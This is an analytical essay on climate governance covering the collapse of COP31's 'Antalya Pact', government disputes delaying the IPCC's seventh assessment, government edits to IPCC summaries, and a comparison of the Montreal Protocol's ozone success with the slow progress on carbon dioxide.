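Four days later the conference ended, two days late, without its political text, the "Antalya Pact". Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, calls it the longest UN climate conference ever. The central dispute was whether to repeat the 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The final draft didn't mention fossil fuels but included the capture and storage of carbon dioxide. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate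 deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the EU wanted the text to build on the results of the first stocktake and refused to accept a weak one just to reach consensus.

Others blame the EU. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that many developing countries were ready to adopt the text despite its flaws, and that the EU threatened to walk out. Much of this account relies on unnamed sources. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News, in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then raised objections about trade. All of these people have an interest in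 how the failure is seen.

The Belém conference had already left fossil fuels out of its main decision, although about 80 countries wanted a road map for giving them up. Hurley, Ainger and colleagues (2025) report in *COP30 wrap* that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia would not accept any new obligation on the subject. The Dubai decision remains in force, since failing to repeat a commitment doesn't repeal it. But governments could not agree in either of the last two years to restate its sentence on fossil fuels, the most prominent result of the first stocktake.

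The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which governments did agree, including work on indicators for adaptation and rules for carbon markets. Two of the items that failed matter for the stocktake. Governments didn't extend their programme of talks on cutting emissions, and Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments also couldn't agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, which might have made the next plans easier to compare. Both items go automatically onto the next conference's agenda.

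The stocktake itself went ahead regardless of the mood in Antalya, because the treaty set its date and its procedure dated from 2018.

### Does collective review hold anybody responsible?

The best argument for reviewing countries together is that they might not agree to anything stricter. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for individual rich countries, with consequences for missing them. The US never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, as it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and members have to keep reporting. However, leniency doesn't guarantee that countries will stay. The US has now left the Paris Agreement twice, even though the agreement gave nobody the power to penalise it.

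Grading countries would also require a standard, and governments have never agreed on one. India's emissions are large in total but small per person, and most of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air came from countries that industrialised early. The same plan can look generous or inadequate depending on whether fairness is judged by present emissions, past emissions or wealth. The parties can measure a collective gap without agreeing on a standard of fairness.

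Critics say collective review lets countries indefinitely avoid settling who should do more. Suppose ten countries need to cut emissions by 60 units between them, and each plans to cut 3. All ten can sign a statement that the total of 30 is far too small, while each still believes that its own 3 is fair and the others should do more. Much the same happened at the launch in Antalya, where Roychowdhury found that countries agreed the world was off track but were divided over who should pay. Campaigners made a related complaint about adaptation, where governments negotiate ever more detailed indicators. "When there is no adaptation on the ground, what are we monitoring?" asked Pooja Dave of Climate Action Network International.

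Ani Dasgupta, who heads the World Resources Institute, called the outcome in Antalya a failure of political leadership and not of the Paris Agreement. He is partly right, because no procedure can make unwilling governments act. But the Agreement's designers knew it would have no penalties and relied on publicity and pressure between governments instead. That pressure has to be directed at particular governments, and the rule against an individual focus prevents them from being named in the one review where governments discuss whether they are doing enough.

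Some organisations outside the stocktake report on individual countries. Climate Action Tracker rates countries' targets and policies. UNEP reported in 2026 that emissions had risen the year before in the US, Indonesia and China and fallen in India, Russia and the EU. The American increase, 133 million tonnes, was by far the largest. Journalists and opposition parties can use such figures at home, where a government may have to answer for them even though it has no duty to do so in the stocktake.

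## How can governments delay or weaken an assessment?

IPCC reports are the main scientific evidence for the stocktake, and governments help produce them, from the outline to the summary. A government that expects a report to cause it trouble can try to delay it, tone down the summary, or withhold money and staff. Because the IPCC works by consensus, the default outcome when governments can't agree matters a lot.

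### Six meetings without a date

Governments normally approve the dates of IPCC reports within minutes, according to Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I. They have been arguing over the dates for the seventh assessment since January 2024. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *60th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-60)* (2024) describes talks in Istanbul that ran through Friday night into Saturday morning. Governments agreed to publish the synthesis report by late 2029, but set no dates for the three main reports that have to come first. They disagree about whether all three should be ready before COP33, the UN climate conference in late 2028, when the second stocktake should end.

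The IPCC had anticipated that its assessments would not line up with the global stocktakes. Stocktakes take place every five years, while the sixth assessment cycle lasted more than seven. Even strict five-year and seven-year cycles would end in the same year only once in 35 years. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* for Third World Network, describes three remedies the Panel considered from 2017 onwards: shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven years and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The group that studied these options could not agree on one.

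| Session | What happened |
|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Governments set a date for the synthesis report only |
| Sofia, July–August 2024 | Most support delivery by mid-2028, but about a dozen developing countries object |
| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Governments agree on the outlines of the reports, but not the dates |
| Lima, October 2025 | A compromise with longer timelines fails |
| Bangkok, March 2026 | The draft agenda omits the timetable; governments restore it but make no decision |
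| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | Governments reduce seven options to four, then run out of time |

In Addis Ababa, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session on its last evening and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). These were the four remaining options:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
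| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the first and last options would deliver all three reports before COP33. The physical-science report would come out in time under every option, so the dispute is about the other two, which also contain the most information on who suffers from climate change and who could cut emissions.

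Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), which cites the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. China and Kenya had also asked for more time. The European Union, small island states, the Least Developed Countries group and many Latin American governments were on the other side. Just before the meeting, ministers from 35 mostly European and island nations criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

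The governments met again online in early December. They agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on dates until a session in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In April 2026, Skea had said that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. By that reckoning, the reports will come out later than 2028, although the authors are still drafting and the argument continues.

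### The case for 2028

Without new reports, negotiators at COP33 would have to rely mainly on the assessments of 2021 and 2022, which came out before 2024, the first calendar year to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The UN climate convention has formally asked the IPCC to fit its work to the stocktake. Adão Soares Barbosa of Timor-Leste saw little point in reports that come too late to inform the stocktake (Civillini, 2024, *IPCC’s input into key UN climate review at risk as countries clash*). Nearly 120 of the 664 authors made a similar point in an open letter after Addis Ababa, according to UA.News.

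Even the early dates would solve only part of the problem. The stocktake's technical phase should end in June 2028. Under the first option, only the physical-science report would be out by then, and the other two would arrive in time only for the political negotiations. India pointed out in Addis Ababa that it was already too late to publish all three before June. Reports published in 2029 could still inform the national plans due in 2030, but governments would already have adopted their collective decision without them.

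### The case for more time

Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Climate Home News in 2024 that a tight timetable would probably produce a report that was "not comprehensive, not robust". She said Kenya's opposition to the timetable was not meant to frustrate the process. Countries with few scientists and officials would find it hard to keep up.

The schedule would indeed be faster than last time. The IPCC chose the authors in August 2025, so those writing about emission cuts would have 37 months under the first option and 47 under the third. Their predecessors had about 51, partly because of delays during the pandemic. Under the first option, governments would also have to approve three summaries within about four months, after reviewing drafts that run to thousands of pages. Saudi Arabia objected to holding approval sessions so close together and to overlapping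 reviews. In a small environment ministry, the same two or three people might have to do all this and prepare for the UN climate talks.

India is also concerned about which research the IPCC will assess. An Indian official told Hindustan Times (*Concerned over bid to rush IPCC report*, 2024) that scientists in developing countries needed time to publish work on equity and on how to share responsibility for emissions cuts. Otherwise, the official expected the assessment to be dominated by research from rich countries, which India thinks largely leaves out these subjects. An earlier cut-off date does favour researchers who already have money and contacts at journals. Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author who works for the agricultural research network CGIAR, also thought a long cycle could work, because there is still little research on adaptation. She said rich countries did not need another report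 to know they should cut emissions.

But extra months help scientists in poorer countries only if they have the means to use them. In Addis Ababa, governments discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter. Funding a second delegate would have met part of Kenya's complaint, but governments did not adopt the change because they could not agree on the dates or the budget.

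The two sides don't divide into rich and poor countries. Although the Least Developed Countries have some of the smallest delegations, they want the earlier dates because they already suffer badly from climate change and need current advice on adapting to it. Zambia suggested keeping to the stocktake's schedule with safeguards, such as reviews that don't overlap and more support for delegates. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

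Critics suspect that the large oil producers and fast-growing emitters simply want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. That would fit Saudi Arabia's opposition to strong recognition of IPCC reports in the UN climate talks. It is less convincing for Kenya, which is not a major oil exporter. Russia replies that fitting the assessment to a negotiation would itself make the science political. Whatever the motives, the objection about inclusion is partly right, and governments that want a delay for other reasons can use it.

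### How a minority holds up a date

The IPCC's rules require members to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can in principle vote on procedural questions under the World Meteorological Organization's general regulations, but they have not done so over the timetable. A defeated minority might contest the reports later, and governments that value unanimous approval of the findings are probably reluctant to outvote anyone on the dates.

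The chair proposes dates, some delegations object, and he sends the question to a smaller group. In Addis Ababa, he didn't set up this group until the second day of five. On the fourth day it began meeting beyond its allotted hours, and the seven options emerged. By the time the session overran, delegates from some developing countries and small islands had left to catch flights home. The Least Developed Countries wanted an early decision, but they supported the suspension because they did not want others to decide without them.

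When governments fail to agree on a publication date, the IPCC has none, and about half a year passes before they meet again. Each postponement makes publication in 2028 harder, so the countries that want 2029 can get much of what they want without persuading anyone. Their objections would have much less effect if the IPCC's rules set a default date that applied until members agreed on another. The Montreal Protocol gives its panels similar protection by requiring an assessment at least every four years.

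### Changing the words

Governments can influence an assessment's wording before its authors start writing. IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz wrote on LinkedIn that some delegates negotiating the outlines in Hangzhou challenged terms such as "fossil fuels", "Paris Agreement" and "NDCs" in the working documents, and had them replaced or deleted. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports her account. Authors can still write about fossil fuels under a heading that doesn't mention them, but they have to find room for the subject themselves.

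Most of the evidence concerns the summaries. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with the versions that governments approved and found that the summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17–53% in recent assessments. They also followed one summary through every stage. Its authors made most of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments, and those changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates focused more on policy relevance, further examples and the finer points of the experts' judgements.

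Several of these researchers had helped to run Working Group II, so they were partly assessing their own work. Counting words can also miss changes that weaken a sentence by adding a qualification. But the researchers found that summaries shrank mainly where a subject was very sensitive and delegates could not agree. Their results don't support the idea that governments routinely cut the science.

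The best-known case is the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, which governments approved in Berlin. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates objected to any passage that might hurt their position in the negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement. Getting approval meant removing everything that made any government uncomfortable, which cut the section on international cooperation by almost 75%. Delegates also removed graphs that grouped countries by income. Some of these showed how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries, whose governments feared that the grouping would later be used to assign them duties.

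The chapters kept the material, so researchers could still find it. Ministers and journalists, who mostly read the summary, were less likely to.

Broad scientific findings have survived better. In Madrid in 1995, the authors proposed to describe the human influence on climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after trying many other adjectives, the delegates settled on "discernible". The change softened the sentence, but governments still accepted for the first time that humans were influencing the climate. In 2021, they approved the word "unequivocal". Governments seem to resist hardest when a summary shows which countries emit most or what those countries might have to do about it, and these are the findings a review of promises most needs.

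The default in the approval session also favours whoever objects. When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, they usually drop it or make it too vague for anyone to oppose.

### Do scientists understate the danger themselves?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend towards caution even without pressure from governments. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate tone, and a colleague who raises a false alarm may lose more credibility than one who understates a danger. A group that must agree on a text may therefore choose the less alarming version.

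Sea level is one example. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s. That range left out any future speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the research was too immature to support a number. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. The next assessment used better ice models, and the top of its likely range for 2100 was 98 cm.

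Global temperature projections don't show the same bias. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations, and 14 were once the researchers corrected for emissions and other influences that differed from the modellers' assumptions. They found no systematic tendency to predict too little or too much warming. The central projection in the IPCC's first report in 1990, 0.3 °C a decade, was too high, largely because greenhouse gases then built up more slowly than assumed.

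The IPCC's record is mixed even on sea level. Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, checked a projection from the mid-1990s. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the following 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 cm, and other errors partly offset this.

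Brysse and colleagues' argument therefore seems strongest for processes that scientists can't yet model well, where they have to choose between a doubtful number and none. It is weaker as a general description of climate science, and the Himalayan glacier error shows that the IPCC can exaggerate too. Removing governments from the assessment would not prevent this kind of caution, because it begins with the scientists who write the assessment.

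### Money and membership

The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, changed sides during this dispute and then left. In Istanbul it led the push for an earlier timetable, according to the Indian official who spoke to Hindustan Times. A year later, under President Trump, its delegates stayed away from Hangzhou, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. NASA also ended a contract for staff who supported Working Group III, whose co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was the agency's chief scientist. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

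American scientists still take part. A group of American universities with observer status nominated authors when the government would not. But these authors may find it harder to get funding for their time, and federal scientists need their employer's permission.

Contributions to the IPCC's trust fund are voluntary, so no member has to replace the American money, though others have done so before. In 2017, during Trump's first term, French president Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover any American shortfall, and the IPCC completed its sixth assessment. The sums are small for a group of governments. The 2027 budget is about 10 million Swiss francs, according to *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, an AFP report carried by Boursorama. The IPCC's authors are unpaid, so the money is valuable largely because it lets them meet.

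The IPCC also needs its members' permission to spend the money it has. In Addis Ababa, governments failed to approve a budget for the rest of the cycle, and Carbon Brief describes the result as a "serious funding crisis". Without an agreement by the end of December, work might have had to stop. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that the authors' open letter warned of delays and a funding crunch.

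A French diplomatic source told AFP that countries favouring later dates tried in December to get a "partial budget" that would have limited the IPCC's work. The source said they gave up when governments from five continents opposed them and China moved towards the majority. This is one side's account. If it is accurate, obstruction was harder here than over the timetable because failing to agree would have done more harm. Authors can keep working without agreed dates, but the lack of an agreed budget could have stopped everything, including the special report on cities.

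The assessment is still vulnerable despite the compromise. Governments postponed funding for some of the meetings needed for the main reports because they had not agreed when to publish the reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026). Vautard said the IPCC's announcement that it could continue its work was "misleading" because it could do so only under very difficult conditions.

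A government that wants a weaker assessment can do more by staying in the IPCC than by leaving. Having left, the United States can no longer delay the schedule or object to a sentence, though the IPCC also loses US funding.

### Why let governments approve the text?

An assessment can lead to strict rules even if governments never approve its summary, as the ozone science panel's work did. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council proposed a compromise in which governments would send more of their comments in writing before the session. It noted that all-night meetings give the most influence to delegates with the most stamina and to countries with large delegations. Small delegations faced the same disadvantage in Addis Ababa.

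However, the ozone parties had other reasons to listen. They had asked for the assessment under a treaty they had all joined, and the technology panel could tell them which substitutes were available. Climate policy affects far more of each economy than ozone policy does, so governments have more reason to look for an excuse to reject the evidence.

Approval takes away one such excuse. *Klimawandel* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa published by Rhein-Zeitung, explains that once governments have approved a summary, they all recognise its findings as a factual basis. Negotiators can then argue about money and targets without first establishing that people are warming the planet. The officials who spent a week on the text also understand it better, and some will brief the ministers who have to act on it.

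A government that approves a report's summary can still refuse to welcome the report. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would let the conference only "note" the report, not "welcome" it. But their own delegations had gone through the summary line by line, so other governments could hold them to it, which they could not have done if only scientists had approved the report.

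## Did policy change because of assessments or because of shocks?

The case for scheduled review depends on governments sometimes acting on a slow harm before a disaster forces them to. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example, but governments signed it 28 months after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the discovery spurred governments on. If that is right, the best-known case of early action was at least partly a reaction to a shock.

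### The ozone hole and the treaty, 1974–1990

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Radiation there breaks them down and releases chlorine, which other researchers had worked out a year earlier could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but consumers in North America and Scandinavia began to boycott spray cans that used CFCs, and the US and several other countries then banned or restricted them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had been growing steadily but levelled off from 1975 to 1984.

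| Date | Step | What people knew about the hole |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | Nothing |
| Late 1970s | The US and others restrict CFC sprays | Nothing |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | Not yet widely known |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the hole | Cause unknown |
| September 1986 | A coalition of US companies accepts international controls | Cause disputed |
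| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Cause disputed |
| March 1988 | An international panel blames CFCs and halons; DuPont says it will stop making CFCs | Cause established |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs | Cause established |

The Vienna Convention committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. At the same conference, two months before the British paper appeared, governments agreed to resume talks on a protocol with limits and aimed to finish within two years. An international scientific assessment was also under way at the time. NASA and other agencies had begun it in 1984, and about 150 scientists worked on it.

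The Antarctic ozone hole surprised nearly everyone. Early-spring ozone over the British station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, and none of the models had predicted this. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explained part of the reason for the surprise to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, and the collapse began only once it passed about 2 parts per billion. He also recalled that satellite computers had rejected the low readings as errors. That can't fully explain the surprise, because NASA's satellite team had experimental maps of the falling ozone levels by late 1984.

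When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists were still arguing over what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some suspected unusual air currents or the 1982 eruption of a Mexican volcano. One team had written that July that chlorine was clearly involved, but the research flights over Antarctica that would settle the question were still under way during the talks. Their first results came out two weeks after the signing.

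In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone had thinned slightly over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Early that month the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had told senators that the evidence did not justify large cuts. Later that month the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

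Governments therefore adopted the Vienna Convention and a timetable for negotiating the Protocol without a triggering event. They agreed to halve CFCs after the ozone hole had appeared but before anyone could explain it. They decided to end CFCs altogether after scientists had explained the hole and found ozone losses elsewhere, so that decision is weak evidence that governments act without a shock.

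### Did the hole influence the negotiators?

Benedick thinks the Protocol was a preventive measure. Measurements over the middle latitudes showed no clear loss of ozone, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions. Most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly, and the American delegation kept it out of the formal talks because a natural explanation might have discredited the case for controls. Benedick credits scientists who worked closely with officials, and governments willing to weigh the risks of waiting. He was judging his own work, which looks more impressive if the hole did not influence the outcome.

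Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, examined the records of the talks and found nothing to contradict Benedick's claim that negotiators did not take the ozone hole into account. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, also writes that major changes in scientific understanding came after the signing.

But official records would not show whether the ozone hole worried the delegates. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that it created a "sense of crisis", which made them more willing to accept precautionary limits based on the same uncertain evidence. She also stresses the role of the people who explained the science to diplomats and chose how to present it. One of them was Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment and showed delegates pictures of the hole. A delegate later compared the effect to a jury hearing evidence that the judge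 then tells it to ignore.

NASA's maps had also reached the public. The New York Times printed one in November 1985, and television programmes showed coloured animations of the hole. It is hard to say how much pressure this put on governments. Ozone received far less coverage than the Chernobyl accident, and participants' memories of what swayed a meeting are not very reliable years later.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) emphasizes the role of an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared a view of the problem and pressed for controls. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas argues that the network's most important achievement was to change the positions of the US government and DuPont, which in turn changed the choices open to everyone else. Other scholars attribute US support for controls to self-interest. The US had already banned most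 CFC sprays, so international limits would make foreign competitors take some of the steps American companies had already taken.

News of the ozone hole came too late to have caused the boycotts, the Vienna Convention or the decision to negotiate a protocol. It could have influenced the coalition of about 500 American companies that accepted international controls in September 1986, but so could the international assessment published a few months earlier. The hole may well have made the limits in the Montreal Protocol stricter, though no one can say by how much.

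The Antarctic ozone hole was an unusual shock because nobody could see or feel it. Governments knew of it only because scientists had measured ozone at the same remote station for decades, and that record was vulnerable. Benedick says that the British government, which then opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic work for political reasons in 1985, and that the American chemical industry's association paid for it instead.

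### The founding of the IPCC

Many people connect the founding of the IPCC with the North American heat wave and drought of 1988. A survey of climate governance research published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, summarises an account in which that summer raised public concern and created the will to act. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda* also lists the extreme weather among the reasons for growing international attention, along with the success of the ozone talks.

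The decision to create the IPCC came a year before the heat wave. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) dates it to June 1987, when the World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for an intergovernmental body to assess climate change. *Origin and Design* (Skodvin) puts the resolution in May. The heat wave may have increased interest in the new panel, but it did not cause the decision.

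The process began with an assessment at a 1985 workshop in Villach, Austria, where scientists concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wanted a climate treaty like the one on ozone and wrote to the US Secretary of State urging action.

American officials disagreed about how to reply. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. An intergovernmental assessment suited all of them because it could prepare the way for a treaty, would give officials a role, and would take time.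 Agrawala adds that the US did not want Tolba to control climate policy as he had controlled the ozone talks.

Governments therefore founded the IPCC in response to scientific findings, but some of its supporters hoped it would delay action. Benedick, who also recommended a climate panel in 1987, recalls that officials normally hostile to environmental policy liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared such control. In 2005 he believed that their fears had largely proved unfounded, but the later disputes over summaries and publication dates suggest that they had some basis.

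Tolba could not repeat what he had done for ozone, because a serious response to climate change meant rebuilding the energy systems that most economies depend on. Several influential governments wanted an ozone treaty before talks on it began, but no such group wanted a climate treaty in 1985. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions had risen by about a third by then.

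### When do governments listen to an assessment?

A research project based at Harvard studied why some assessments influence decisions and others sit unread. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, argue that it depends on three judgements by the people who receive them:

- Salience: does the assessment deal with a decision they actually face?
- Credibility: do they believe the science?
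- Legitimacy: do they think the process was fair to them and took account of their interests?

Different audiences may judge the same assessment differently. A forecast that a meteorologist trusts may be useless to a farmer if it arrives after planting, and a government may reject a sound report because none of its own scientists took part. Improving one quality of an assessment can also damage another. When governments approve an IPCC summary line by line, they are more likely to accept it as legitimate, but some readers will trust the science less.

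Cash, Clark and colleagues tested these ideas in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* by comparing case studies of water management in the US, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They looked at how institutions that link researchers with decision-makers handle salience, credibility and legitimacy at once, often for several audiences.

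Agrawala's history of the IPCC, written for the same project, describes the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which is a useful comparison. The organisations behind the Villach workshop set up the group in 1986. Its six members were highly respected, but it had no money of its own, no precise list of subjects and no duty to report to governments. One observer likened the members to private consultants for the heads of the three sponsoring organisations. The recommendations from workshops held in the group's name did not come out until 1990, when the IPCC's first report overshadowed them, and the group never met again.

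One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, had become the IPCC's first chairman. He believed that developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and officials had taken part. The advisory group and the IPCC drew on much the same science, so the difference in their influence supports the idea that legitimacy matters. According to Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, taking part in the IPCC taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. But the IPCC also had American backing and more resources, and the comparison can't separate these advantages from legitimacy.

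Researchers who interview people afterwards for case studies like these can also mistake a result of influence for its cause, because people who acted on a report may remember it as more relevant and fair than they thought it at the time. The theory is also better at explaining whether people take an assessment seriously than whether they solve the problem. Emissions still rose even though governments asked for the IPCC's reports, helped plan them and approved their summaries.

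### The world avoided

Researchers estimate what the ozone controls have achieved by running a model of the atmosphere and climate twice. In the first run, emissions follow the Montreal Protocol. In the second, there is no Protocol and CFC use keeps growing. The damage that occurs only in the second run is called the "world avoided".

In 2009 Paul Newman and other researchers published a simulation in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Later simulations added the effects on climate, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Young and colleagues (2021), cited in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), found that without the Protocol the world would be about 2.5 °C warmer at the end of this century. The gases themselves would account for 1.7 °C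 of this, and another 0.85 °C would come from ultraviolet light damaging plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide.

Most of this benefit is still to come. The ozone science panel, cited by Andersen and colleagues, estimates that the phase-out had avoided 0.17 °C (± 0.06 °C) of warming by 2015–2024 and will have avoided 0.79 °C (± 0.24 °C) by 2041–2060. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the controls will also prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among people in the US born between 1890 and 2100.

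All these figures depend on what people would have done without the treaty. If production grew 3% a year, it would be about 28 times as high in 2100 as in 1987. Governments and companies would probably not have kept increasing production while the ozone layer disappeared, and emissions had already stayed flat for almost a decade before the treaty. The simulations are therefore best read as an upper limit on the treaty's effect. They compare controls with no controls, so they do not measure what the assessments added. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the real world with one in which governments acted later or agreed on weaker limits.

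A calculation published in 2007, which IGSD also quotes, at least separates the early measures from the Protocol. By that calculation, the Protocol alone had delayed warming by 7–12 years. If the count starts from Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, and so includes the boycotts and national bans, the delay was 13–18 years assuming emissions would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, and 31–45 years assuming 7%. At the lower growth rate, about six years of the delay came from the early measures, which people took because of a theory, before anyone had measured any damage.

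### Why ozone and not carbon dioxide?

The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that world production of ozone-depleting substances fell 98%, from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016. UNEP says nearly 99% of the banned substances have been phased out. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, however, have risen by roughly two-thirds over six IPCC cycles, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38.2 billion now.

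Both problems had regular scientific assessments, so the assessments alone cannot explain this difference. The problems differ in many other ways:

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes or emits them | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every business and household |
| Alternatives | Available for sprays by the late 1970s, and for most other uses within a few years of the treaty | Cheap for much electricity, harder for steel, cement and aviation |
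| Cost | Lower than companies had predicted | Large investments across whole economies |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund that pays the extra cost of complying | Finance that governments dispute at every conference |
| Trade | Parties may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty | The Paris Agreement has no such rule |

The payments and trade rules strengthened each other. During the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The fund addressed that complaint by offering money to countries that joined, while the trade rules made it costly to stay out. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer places to buy or sell the chemicals.

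These advantages did not lead to a phase-out by themselves. Spray-can makers had found substitutes by the late 1970s, but producers then promoted CFCs for other uses, such as cleaning electronics. According to Andersen and colleagues, emissions rose rapidly from 1985 to 1987 and began to fall only after governments signed the Protocol. The industry was equally concentrated before and after the signing.

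The treaty also created some of these advantages. Its limits were stricter than the best technology available in 1987 could meet, and Benedick argues that this made research into alternatives profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T and a small Florida company found a way to clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit. The technology panel could then tell governments which deadlines were realistic, as it did before the London meeting. Assessment probably contributed most here, by helping governments act on a problem that was already fairly easy to solve.

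Nitrous oxide is a fairer comparison than carbon dioxide because the same ozone panels assess it for the same governments. Despite their assessments, the Protocol still does not cover nitrous oxide, which is a harder problem because farmers have no simple substitute for the fertiliser that produces it.

The boycotts and the Vienna Convention show that people sometimes act on a slow harm before they can see any damage, and the record on carbon dioxide shows that a respected assessment does not guarantee action. But nobody has observed an ozone treaty without its panels, or climate policy without the IPCC, so we can't tell from these cases how much the assessments changed policy. The choice of cases may also mislead, because a treaty that became famous for succeeding is likely to make its methods look more reliable than they are. Haas says in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years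 Ago* that the Montreal Protocol is widely seen as the "poster child" of environmental governance.

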